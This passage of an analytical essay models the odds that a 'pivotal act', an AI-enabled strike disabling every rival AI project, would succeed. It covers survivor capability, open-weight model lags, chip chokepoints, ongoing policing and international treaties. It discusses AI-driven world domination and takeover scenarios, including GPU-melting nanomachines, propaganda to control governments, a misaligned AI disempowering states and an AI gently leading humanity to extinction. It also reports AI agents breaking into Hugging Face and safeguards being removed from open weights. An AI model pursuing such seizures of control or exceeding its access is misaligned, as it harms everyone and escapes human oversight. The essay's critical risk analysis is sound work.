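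An attacker could avoid giving this warning by making all three attempts on each target at once. It would then have to make 90 attempts instead of about 33, because it couldn't wait to see which targets had survived. The attempts would also be less independent, since an error in the information they shared could spoil all three. Striking many states at the same moment would be difficult and would add another possible cause of failure.

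Even the modelled strike on Russia might have taken long enough for the Russians to organize a limited retaliation. Wirtz noted that it seemed to last several days, with bombers possibly flying more than one mission, and that it did not target Russia's command centres.

Some of the states with AI programmes have nuclear weapons, and they could retaliate even if an attack destroyed all their data centres. To prevent this, an attacker would also have to target those weapons. At a success rate of 0.999 per target, the chance of disabling all 30 AI projects is 97%. Adding 799 nuclear targets, as many as in the model of Russia, would reduce the chance of disabling everything to 44%.

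The attacker may also have less to fight with after the first wave. According to Wirtz, the United States would have used almost its whole strategic arsenal on Russia and might have fallen behind Britain, France, China or even Israel until it rebuilt. A developer that used its best methods on 28 rivals could be similarly weakened against the other two, who would now know those methods.

### Could a superhuman AI bring p close to 1?

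Defenders of pivotal acts can answer that a superhuman AI would do much better than these human attackers. It might detect a secret project from scattered clues that no analyst would connect, prepare a separate plan for each target, and predict how the survivors would react.

A far more capable attacker could also invent something new. Yudkowsky's placeholder is a swarm of microscopic machines that spread through the open air, find GPUs and melt them. These machines would overcome both problems with repeated strikes. They would search everywhere instead of working from a list of known addresses, which would reduce h, and they would keep trying until they succeeded. If such machines worked, secrecy would give a project little protection, and the number of targets would hardly matter.

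Delaney describes how a developer might become this powerful. Once AI can automate AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, because algorithms can still improve a great deal and many more chips can be produced. The leader could turn its advantage into economic and industrial strength and then into military power, including new kinds of weapons.

To have a 99% chance of stopping all 30 rivals, even such an AI could fail against only about one target in 3,000. If a target could survive in ten equally likely ways, each could happen only about once in 30,000 attempts. The AI would need to fail roughly that rarely at finding hidden projects, building reliable equipment and judging its own results.

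The LessWrong commenter, who had argued that building takes far longer than designing, gave several reasons why an AI couldn't skip the building. New machines often need other new machines to make them, and no existing factory can switch to an unfamiliar product without people to refit and supply it. Even a perfect design might fail at first because a worker connected the wrong wires. The commenter also doubted that an AI could replace all physical testing with simulation, since some questions in physics require experiments.

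The commenter gave two examples of slow production. Chips take about 14 to 24 weeks to go from raw materials to finished products, and Pfizer had aimed to cut the time to make a batch of its COVID-19 vaccine, whose design was already complete, from 15 weeks to eight. A superintelligence could shorten such delays, but the commenter was unsure whether the physical limit for making a product might be ten weeks or one.

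That uncertainty matters because, by Yudkowsky's estimate, the leader has only about two years before five others catch up. Two years would allow seven or eight rounds of building and testing if each had to wait 12 to 15 weeks for parts, or about a hundred if each took one week.

A long construction period would also give rivals time to notice. Delaney thinks that if AI capabilities take off over months or years, China will probably see what is happening and be able to respond. If such a warning raised the share of projects out of reach from 2% to 5%, the highest possible chance of total success would fall from 55% to 21%, even if the attacker's weapon had become much better in the meantime.

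The commenter's argument also has a gap, because it assumes that the AI needs roughly the same supply chains and factories as human engineers. The commenter accepted that the argument would fail if an AI could supply a recipe for self-replicating machines that people could follow at home with tweezers and ordinary materials. Nobody has shown that such a recipe exists or ruled it out.

Some appeals to superhuman ability are circular. Delaney defines a decisive strategic advantage as one that gives a state a negligible chance of failing to achieve its strategic objectives against any adversary. If "superhuman AI" means an AI that confers this advantage, p is close to 1 by definition. Anyone making this argument still needs to show that the first developer will have such an AI before its rivals do, and early enough to use it.

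An exchange about the GPU-melting machines has the same weakness. One participant expected chip designers to work out how the machines recognized GPUs and then design hardware that fooled them. The reply was that a developer with such machines could also make further moves. That may be true, but it assumes the developer would be able to overcome this specific difficulty.

The argument can avoid circularity by including an estimate of the probability that the AI will be good enough. Suppose that a sufficiently capable AI has a 0.9999 chance of disabling each target, and a less capable one has the usual 0.95 chance. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the chance of stopping all 30 rivals is about 61%. To raise that chance to 90%, the developer must be about 88% sure that its AI is the more capable kind, and to raise it to 99%, about 99% sure. The developer would need that confidence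 before acting, and small tests against a few easy targets would not justify it.

It would also have to trust the AI. Yudkowsky thinks that releasing such machines across the whole Earth would pose a huge alignment problem, much harder than that of the easiest pivotal act he can see. An AI powerful enough to make p nearly 1 could therefore be much more dangerous to use. He has not said publicly what the easier act is, so nobody else can estimate its chance of reaching every rival.

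## What could one surviving project do, and how soon?

An act that misses a few rivals could still succeed if none of them can build a dangerous AI in time. Let s be the chance that a survivor is a capable survivor, meaning one that would reach dangerous AI before anyone stopped it. A target then ruins the plan only if it survives, with probability q, and is also capable, with probability s. If the targets are independent:

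chance of total success = (1 − q·s)^N

"Total success" now means leaving no capable survivor. In the running example, the chance of total success is 21% if every survivor is capable (s = 1) and 86% if only one in ten is (s = 0.1). This chance depends on q and s only through their product, so cutting s to a tenth helps the attacker exactly as much as cutting the failure rate q to a tenth.

| s | 30 targets, p = 0.95 | 30 targets, p = 0.90 | 500 targets, p = 0.95 |
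|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 4% | practically zero |
| 0.5 | 47% | 21% | practically zero |
| 0.2 | 74% | 55% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 74% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 97% | 78% |

The critics' argument therefore depends on s as much as on p. An attacker with a p of 0.95 who wants a 99% chance of success against 30 targets needs s to be no higher than about one in 150.

Much of the uncertainty about s applies to all survivors at once, because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous AI would take. If it takes little, nearly every survivor could build one, and if it takes a great deal, hardly any could. Someone who thinks these two cases equally likely should average the act's chances of success in each, 21% and 100%, to get 61%. Using an s of 0.5 instead gives 47%.

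For a single survivor, s depends on two lengths of time: how long it needs to reach dangerous AI, and how long others need to stop it. They might strike again, persuade its government to close it, or build defences that make its AI harmless. Suppose the survivor needs d months, and the others are equally likely to stop it in any month and take m months on average. Then:

s = e^(−d/m)

If the survivor's delay and the average time needed to stop it are both a year, s is 37%. To bring s down to 10%, the delay must be about 2.3 times the average time needed to stop the survivor.

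### How far followers trail the leaders

The best-documented followers are developers that publish their models' weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each major open-weight model. Several of the best open-weight models were two to six months behind when they came out. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026, using its own index of capabilities.

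The gap tends to be wider in cybersecurity, one of the skills that could make an AI dangerous. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports tests of two leading open-weight models by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in mid-2026, puts the better one four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in overall capabilities, whereas AISI found the same model only five months behind on short cybersecurity tasks.

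A model with a good overall score can still have serious weaknesses. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in 41 tests on recent software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest models managed it in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the strongest American models completed 28.5. These results fit Amodei's estimate better than the benchmarks did.

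*How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for. It found that public benchmarks understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months could mean a true gap of nearly eight. Some of that discrepancy may come from companies hosting open models badly. The newsletter Interconnects also suggests that a popular index may overstate open models' abilities, but predicts that they will stay close to the leaders in coding.

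All these figures measure how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that how long the follower would need to reach today's frontier is a separate question. That second gap is the one that matters for a pivotal act, and estimating it requires a forecast that depends on computing power, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

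The lag would probably be longer for a lone survivor than for today's followers, who can learn from the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power keep up. They can invent better methods, but the leaders have at least as much talent and can run more experiments. They can copy published or leaked ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. They can also train on a stronger model's outputs, which is usually called distillation. Epoch AI's rough guess is that this shrinks a tenfold computing disadvantage severalfold but doesn't eliminate it.

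A successful act would leave the survivor with no leader to copy except the attacker, which would presumably keep its AI to itself. If followers depend heavily on distillation, this loss would slow the survivor considerably. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's uneven results. The survivor could still use outputs it had already saved. Distilling the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 takes only about four billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and according to Epoch AI, the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

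The lag of open-weight models is little help in estimating how soon a survivor could act if it was itself one of the leaders. A rival laboratory that was level with the attacker would have nothing to catch up on if its chips and staff escaped the attack.

### How much computing a survivor would need

Some models come close to the frontier with far less computing than the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/86 as much as Grok 4, which came out half a year earlier. Their scores on Epoch's index are almost the same (148.2 and 147.4). The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 matched the three-months-older Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the computing.

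DeepSeek has since trained a larger model. LabIndex's *DeepSeek V4* reports that the Pro version uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 2,000 H100s would take 14 weeks to do that much computation, compared with eight weeks for the Kimi K2.5 run.

These comparisons understate the resources needed to catch up. Epoch AI marks its estimate for Grok 4 as speculative and thinks xAI probably used its computing inefficiently. The final training run is also only part of the total, because AI companies use most of their computing for experiments. This is true even of MiniMax and Zhipu, two followers that can copy a good deal from others.

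Better algorithms and training data steadily reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance, but estimates of the pace vary widely. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, reports Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3 turns computing into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests an eightfold gain in three months, and comparing Kimi K2.5 with Grok 4 suggests an 86-fold gain in about six. Neither comparison shows the real pace of algorithmic progress, because distillation may have helped the later model and the earlier one may have used more computing than it needed. A reasonable guess is that efficiency improves by a factor of 2.5 to eight each year.

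At those rates, a training run of 10^25 FLOP could match a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model in two to four years. But a lone survivor could not count on the same pace. The whole field produced the past gains through enormous numbers of experiments, and the act would have shut down nearly all of the field. Epoch AI adds that some innovations, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models), help more in large training runs than in small ones. The survivor would keep everything others had published before the act, but would have to make most later discoveries itself.

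### Training at several sites

A surviving project might divide its training among several buildings so that no single one attracted attention. Google and OpenAI have reportedly trained leading models across multiple sites, but they could use very fast connections between large sites. Hidden sites with ordinary internet connections would find this much harder, because the chips have to combine their results repeatedly during training.

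Kimi K3's weights, for example, take up roughly 1.5 terabytes at about four bits per parameter. Sending them once takes more than three hours at one gigabit per second, but two minutes at 100 gigabits per second. Developers can reduce the traffic between sites by combining results less often or by training a small addition to the model instead of the whole thing. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks, is also easier to divide among sites, since each can work on different attempts.

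Spreading out therefore seems most realistic for a state with its own fast lines. A small group would mainly use it to improve an existing model.

### Restarting from saved weights

A surviving project that has saved model weights can skip the most expensive part of the work, which is training a model from scratch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* says that Moonshot also released much of its training software but not its training data, so outsiders can continue training the model but cannot reproduce it from scratch.

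Continuing to train an existing model can be quick. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open-source software for language models, trained a small addition to Kimi K3 in 12 hours and raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 43% to 77%. Applied Compute, which sells this kind of training, says it trained a coding agent from Kimi K3 within a day. Each result concerns a single skill that is easy to test automatically, and improving such a skill is much easier than improving all of a model's abilities at once.

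The developer's safeguards would not stop a surviving project either. AISI notes that people with access to a model's weights can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

Experienced staff would help because they know which experiments have failed and how to keep a large training run going. But Epoch AI assumes that even a developer that knows exactly what to do needs about three months for a new run. A surviving project that had to train a new model would therefore rarely need less time than that.

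### A small survivor with published weights

A surviving group might have 2,000 H100s, some experienced staff and the best published model. In this example, the attacker's AI is only just powerful enough to be dangerous, and the published model took 10^25 FLOP to train and is eight months behind. The eight months allow for benchmarks that understate the gap. If frontier computing keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithms become another 2.5 to eight times as efficient each year, eight months of progress are equivalent to having five to 12 times as much computing.

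The group would then need between 5 × 10^25 and 12 × 10^25 FLOP with existing methods. Its chips can perform about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP a year, so training alone would take between 17 months and three years. If half of the chips' time were spent on experiments, it would take three to six years. The group could shorten this by finding better methods, though breakdowns and mistakes would lengthen it. One and a half to six years seems a reasonable estimate of the delay, as long as the group cannot get many more chips.

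AI could speed up the group's research. Kimi K3's weights alone fill the memory of about 19 H100s, so 2,000 chips could run several dozen copies of the model, but chips running the model could not train anything at the same time.

The estimate depends heavily on where the threshold for dangerous AI lies. If the threshold were another year of progress beyond the attacker's own system, the same chips would need at least 18 years to reach it. If the published model were close to the threshold, a few weeks might be enough. But then the attacker would have acted almost too late, since everybody else who had downloaded the weights could do the same.

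The group could use the published model to cause harm long before it built anything new. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. Such attacks could do serious damage, but far less than the catastrophe a pivotal act is supposed to prevent.

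### A hidden state programme with its cluster intact

Suppose a secret state programme keeps the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, about as many as Huawei's site at Horinger had in August 2026. Its latest model took 10^26 FLOP to train and is eight months behind the attacker's. The programme needs 5 × 10^26 to 12 × 10^26 FLOP to catch up, and its chips can perform about 1.5 × 10^27 in a year. Training would take four to nine months, or nine to 19 months if half the chips' time went on experiments.

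The programme might also have stolen the attacker's weights. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, at least with present security. A recent copy could reduce the delay to weeks, though Delaney cautions that even with the same models, China might not be able to compete because it has fewer chips. A reasonable range for this survivor's delay is therefore a few weeks to a year and a half.

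A cluster of that size would be hard to hide. One with 20,000 H100s would be easier to hide, but training alone would take between a year and a half and three years, so the programme would be much more like the small survivor.

State programmes would probably be harder to stop as well. If the small group needs three years and others take a year on average to stop it, s is 5%. If the state programme needs nine months and others take two years on average to stop it, s is 69%. The stopping times are guesses, but the difference between the two cases is likely to be large.

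This difference matters because the targets most likely to survive may also be the most capable. In the earlier example, each of 27 companies is disabled with probability 0.999, and each of three state programmes with probability 0.80. If s is 0.05 for a company and 0.7 for a state programme, the average over all 30 targets is about 0.12. Using that average for every target gives a 93% chance of total success, but the separate values give only 64%. An attacker should therefore estimate s for the rivals it is most likely to miss, not for a typical rival.

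### How a survivor's behaviour might change

Both cases assume that the survivor works at its usual pace, but after a worldwide attack on AI developers, a government might give a surviving company money, protection and other people's chips. Epoch AI mentions the "four-minute mile" effect, in which others put far more effort into copying something once one laboratory shows that it is possible. A pivotal act would show every government what a powerful AI can do.

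The survivor would also have strong reasons to work in secret, which would make it harder to stop. It might take less care if it expected a second attack, and that could make its AI more dangerous at the same level of capability. Some followers are already less cautious than the leaders. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a wider lag in safety among open models.

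On the other hand, a survivor could lose its suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Zhipu allegedly delayed releases in 2026 after tighter American rules reduced its access to rented chips. Such restrictions, together with stronger defences against distillation, could increase the lag of Chinese models from 3–6 months to about nine months. These developers could still buy from other suppliers and learn from competitors, whereas a survivor might be able to do neither.

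A company would probably also lose most of its customers, because they were afraid or because it had gone into hiding, and then it couldn't pay for chips and staff out of revenue. A state programme doesn't need customers and may have its own source of chips. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that DeepSeek tested part of V4's system on Huawei chips as well as Nvidia's. State support and the loss of suppliers would therefore tend to widen the difference between the two cases.

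An attacker might struggle to judge whether a survivor was far enough behind to ignore. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and American policies seemed to imply that a larger lead was always better. A developer that thought the same way would treat every survivor as too capable to ignore, whatever the evidence about its chips.

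### When a survivor is not a failure

All of this assumes that a rival's advanced AI would be catastrophic. Many people doubt that, and they may not count a capable survivor as a failure. Suppose 30 projects each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if left alone. Without a pivotal act, the total risk would be 26%. An act with the usual 95% success rate per target would reduce it to 1.5%, even though one or two projects would probably survive. If every project left alone were certain to cause a catastrophe, the same act would reduce the risk only from 100% to 79%.

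The weakest-link condition is therefore strictest for the people who are most pessimistic about AI, who are also most likely to think a pivotal act is necessary. Those who are less worried can accept a few surviving projects, but they have less reason to start a conflict with every other AI power. The assumption that projects fail independently is doubtful, though, because if alignment is so hard that one project fails at it, the others may well fail for the same reason.

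Some people would welcome a survivor because it could prevent the attacker from dominating everyone else. Delaney thinks reasonable people can disagree greatly about whether a future shared between the United States and China is better than one dominated by the United States. He also notes that a misaligned American AI could disempower both countries. A surviving rival with a similarly capable AI might be the only actor able to resist it.

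One small example of a rival's model offering protection came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated and argues that attackers adapt much faster than defenders such as hospitals. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models, so a project can help with defence without matching the leader. Against an AI strong enough to shut down every other project in the world, a survivor would probably have to be much closer to the frontier, where its own AI could be just as dangerous.

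## Which pivotal acts do not depend on reaching each rival?

In most of the calculations so far, the attacker has to stop each rival separately, so every extra rival lowers its chances. Some proposals try to avoid this. A developer could cut off a supply that all its rivals need, police AI development for years instead of relying on one attack, work so much faster than its rivals that they hardly matter, or persuade them to stop. These plans can still fail in many ways, but some leave time to notice and correct mistakes.

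### Cutting off the supply of chips

A chokepoint is a supplier or facility on which all or nearly all AI projects depend. The chip industry has several, including the Dutch company ASML. According to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026), ASML is the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuits onto silicon. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that it sold just 17 of these machines in the third quarter of 2026. cash.ch's *ASML mit Rekordumsatz und optimistischem Ausblick* (2026) puts ASML's share of the whole market for circuit-printing machines, including older types, at about 94%.

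TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other companies, is nearly as dominant at the next stage. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* describes it as the maker of almost every leading AI chip, and Focus Taiwan reports that it had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data quickly enough. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), three companies supply all of it: SK Hynix (50%), Samsung (33%) and Micron (18%). These shares total 101% because of rounding.

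To stop the production of AI chips, an attacker would need to succeed at only one stage. Suppose it has an independent 95% chance of shutting down each company. It would then have a 95% chance of stopping TSMC and an 86% chance of stopping all three memory makers. If either is enough, its chance of halting production is 99.3%, whether the world has 30 AI projects or 500. Shutting down ASML would take longer to affect production, because chip factories could keep using the machines they already have. But they would lose ASML's maintenance and upgrades, which earned the company €3.3 billion in a single quarter, according to IO+'s *ASML raises revenue forecast amid sustained AI demand* (2026).

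These companies don't supply quite everyone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper. The Chinese memory maker CXMT's share of the ordinary memory market grew from 4% to 10% in a year, though Counterpoint Research lists no Chinese supplier of high-bandwidth memory. ASML may not sell its most advanced machines to China, which gives China a strong reason to develop its own. If a Chinese state programme could rely on domestic factories, a supply cut would miss one of the rivals most likely to survive a direct attack.

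A bigger problem is the number of chips already in use. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which between 12 and 16 million were probably running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Stanford HAI puts the world's capacity at 17.1 million. Even 12 million could complete about 120 training runs the size of Grok 4's simultaneously in 14 weeks. SpaceXAI had the least computing power of the five leading developers that Epoch AI compares, but its 615,000 H100-equivalents could complete one such run in about 16 days. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, or about a million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled chips.

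A supply cut would leave all these chips running. Epoch AI thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. If production had stopped then, most of the chips would still be working in 2028. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract worn-out chips from its totals, because newer ones vastly outnumber them. Developers could also take over chips from other uses, since the five leaders together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power.

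A cut would still slow everyone down. Suppose that the world's computing power would otherwise triple each year and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is near the low end of the earlier estimate. The combined gain would be ninefold a year with new chips but only threefold without them, so the same progress would take twice as long. It might take even longer, because researchers need chips to find better algorithms.

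This delay could help an attacker who also struck its rivals directly. In the running example, if a survivor needs a year to reach dangerous AI and others need a year on average to stop it, the chance that no survivor gets there is 57%. If a chip shortage doubles the survivor's time to two years, the chance rises to 82%. A supply cut alone disables no rival, so it cannot stop one that is only months away from dangerous AI. If the rivals are further behind, an attacker whose supply cut failed could see that new chips were still reaching customers, and would probably have time to try again.

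### Preventing new projects for good

Yudkowsky's example of burning all GPUs would eliminate the chips already in use. A commenter on Critch's post asked what the successful team was supposed to do next. The commenter argued that every government would regard the team as an enemy and try to destroy it. Even if the team survived, countries would rebuild their chip factories and resume AI development, in a more hostile world and with a fiercer race.

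A defender of pivotal acts accepted that something would also have to stop anyone from making new GPUs, but denied that this would require military force. An AI might win governments over with propaganda, or build long-lasting machines that destroyed GPUs and did little else. The defender offered these as illustrations rather than realistic plans.

The sceptic thought this conceded the point, because a team that controlled governments through propaganda would still be a world government. An AI that could safely put the team in that position might be no easier to build than a fully aligned one, and the plan's appeal had been that a more limited AI would be enough. The sceptic had also never heard of a version that seemed likely to work. MIRI might have had one that it considered too dangerous to publish, but outsiders had to consider that MIRI might be fooling itself.

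Continued policing, however, would greatly improve the odds. Suppose the first attack leaves all 30 rivals able to start again in secret. Each needs 12 months, and inspectors have a 50% chance of finding each project in any given month. If each month's search is independent, a project has a one in 4,096 chance of escaping for the whole year, and the inspectors have a 99.3% chance of finding all 30 in time. A single attack with a 50% success rate against each target would almost never disable all 30. The inspectors do better because they can find a project in a later month if they miss it the first time.

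Real searches would not be fully independent, since a project that is well hidden in March will probably be well hidden in April. If each project has a 2% chance of escaping every inspection, the chance of finding all 30 falls to about 55%. But a hidden project may become easier to find as it grows, because buying chips, using more electricity and hiring people could each reveal it.

Policing also gets harder as algorithms improve. If a project needs only three months instead of 12, it escapes monthly inspections one time in eight, and the chance of catching all 30 falls to about 2%. The inspectors would have to search much more often, or suppress AI research as well.

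Somebody would therefore need enormous power over the world's computers for as long as the danger lasted, perhaps permanently. Inspectors who overlook a data centre can go back to it, but putting the wrong people in charge of the inspectors would be much harder to undo, because the policing would have kept everyone else from building an AI strong enough to resist them.

### Outrunning the rivals

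Arbital's fifty uploaded researchers would not disable any rivals. They would have far more time than their rivals and could check their work as carefully as they liked.

For this plan to work, an AI would have to design a scanner that copied human minds accurately, the computers would have to be fast enough, the researchers would have to stay sane, and they would have to solve alignment. If each step has an independent 95% chance of success, the plan has about an 81% chance of working. The number of rivals doesn't affect that figure unless one of them builds a dangerous AI before the researchers finish. The developer could also correct some mistakes. One commenter under Critch's post suggested testing the scanner on small pieces of tissue and then on increasingly complex animals before using it on people.

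Others doubted that uploading would arrive in time to help. A computer that can run a human mind can presumably run an AI at least as capable, so somebody might already have built an AI beyond human ability by the time anyone could upload researchers. One reply was that a limited AI could design much faster computers specifically for the uploads. The person who suggested this thought neuroscience would be a bigger obstacle, because an AI that understood brains well enough to copy them would probably have to be fairly general, which would make it harder to trust.

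Even a correct solution to alignment protects nobody until developers use it. If the researchers published their solution and left 30 rivals to apply it, each with an independent 95% chance of doing so properly, there would be only a 21% chance that all 30 succeeded. The researchers could instead build an aligned superintelligence first and use it to restrain everyone else. Building it first would then be preparation for another pivotal act, though probably with a much more capable AI.

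Removing every rival might not give people much more time either. In one thought experiment, an AI permanently shuts down all competing projects and ensures that the next AI people build will pursue exactly the goal they choose. Pressures within the winning side still force it to launch a superintelligence soon, so people have to choose the goal in a hurry. Nearly all the proposals are good, but one has an unnoticed flaw: an AI with that goal would give people long and pleasant lives while gently leading humanity to extinction over a few dozen generations. If that proposal's supporters won the political argument, the AI would faithfully carry it out.

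The scenario is contrived and includes no estimate of how likely such pressure is. But it shows a real gap in the case for stopping rivals, because stopping them relieves only the pressure they create. The winners might still be impatient, or afraid of losing control before they could finish.

### Sharing the work among many parties

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) thinks that humanity may need to change course dramatically, but he does not want one institution to bring that about alone. He proposes a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system" that would make the internet far more secure and include a network of devices for shutting down equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed the system on the world, but a pivotal process if several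 states and companies designed, built and installed different parts of it.

Critch considers the shared approach safer because it would not change the whole world at once. He also thinks it would be easier, since a laboratory that plans to shut down all the others frightens them and may make them race to act first. Such a laboratory also has to employ people willing to violate other people's property and borders, and those people might one day turn on their employer. He does not predict that a shared process would succeed.

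Yudkowsky replied that somebody would still have to run the devices and monitor every computer in the world, and he asked what would happen to countries that refused. He had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and he thought Critch's alternative sounded milder mainly because it was vague. Other readers objected that nobody knows how to detect rogue AI automatically, and that software complex enough to do it would probably have flaws the rogue AI could exploit. They also warned that a false alarm might lead a system in the United States to attack equipment in China.

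Spreading the work does not remove the weakest-link condition if one country outside the network could still host a dangerous project. But partial success is worth much more than it would be in an attack. If 25 of 30 countries have joined, the other five can join later, whereas an attacker who has disabled 25 of 30 rivals faces five who now expect to be attacked.

### Would governments agree to stop?

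Yudkowsky challenged Critch to get gain-of-function research banned before counting on worldwide action against AI. One commenter thought the comparison might be too pessimistic, since an AI that could overthrow a government would threaten states more directly than a laboratory-made disease. Another answered that COVID-19 had severely strained the United States and China, and that a deadlier disease could do far more damage. AI also promises enormous profits, which gain-of-function research does not, and this makes AI harder to ban.

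Support for a slowdown has grown since that exchange. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that by July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories accept that competition prevents any one lab from slowing alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off cooperating, but each has a reason not to. A petition can't solve that problem, but it weakens the argument that the people building AI would never accept limits.

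MIRI has published a draft of such limits, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at 30% of their theoretical speed they would need more than three years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

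To enforce these rules, intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors at data centres would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues point out that the absolute number of chips that escape monitoring matters, not their share of the total. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, inspectors must find more than 99.5% of them to leave fewer than 100,000 unmonitored, and more than 99.99% to leave fewer than 2,000.

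The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable. Without these restrictions, Scher and colleagues expect the computing needed for a given level of performance to keep falling by a factor of three each year. After three years, one H100 could do the work that previously took 27, and the limit of 16 chips would offer little protection. Some advances also come suddenly; the transformer alone may have reduced the computing required by a factor of about seven. Inspectors could interview researchers and check whether permitted training runs used any new methods. This would be easier because few people have the necessary skills, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands, but the restrictions would severely limit their work.

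### One state outside the agreement

A treaty can also fail because of a single state, which could stay outside and build what the others have given up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Suppose 30 states could each eventually build a dangerous AI, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing to join or cheating. The chance that at least one does so is 79%, the same as the chance of at least one survivor in the running example.

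But a state that refuses does not yet have a dangerous AI, and it still needs chips to build one. The coalition could use its influence over ASML, TSMC and the memory makers to withhold them. It could also impose sanctions, then try to disrupt the project if those failed. If it stopped nine out of ten such states in time, the chance that none built a dangerous AI would be 86%. Under the treaty, the coalition could keep using the chip chokepoint to apply pressure instead of using it only once, at least against states that could not make their own chips.

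That pressure would work much less well against the United States or China. If one of them left, the coalition would lose half its leadership and perhaps its control over part of the chip supply. The departing state could also start quickly, because the draft lets countries keep their chips to run existing models. If the chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, a state would need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version to preserve the benefits of today's AI and make the agreement politically easier.

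The agreement would also have to hold for a long time, possibly decades. If each year brought an independent 1% chance of a violation that nobody stopped, the agreement would have an 82% chance of lasting 20 years and a 61% chance of lasting 50. Governments could reduce the annual risk by tightening the rules after a narrow escape, but they could not do the same after a single failed attack that led to catastrophe. They would first have to sign the agreement, though, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the full version does not exist. They suggest beginning with measures that build trust and make each country's AI work more visible to the others.
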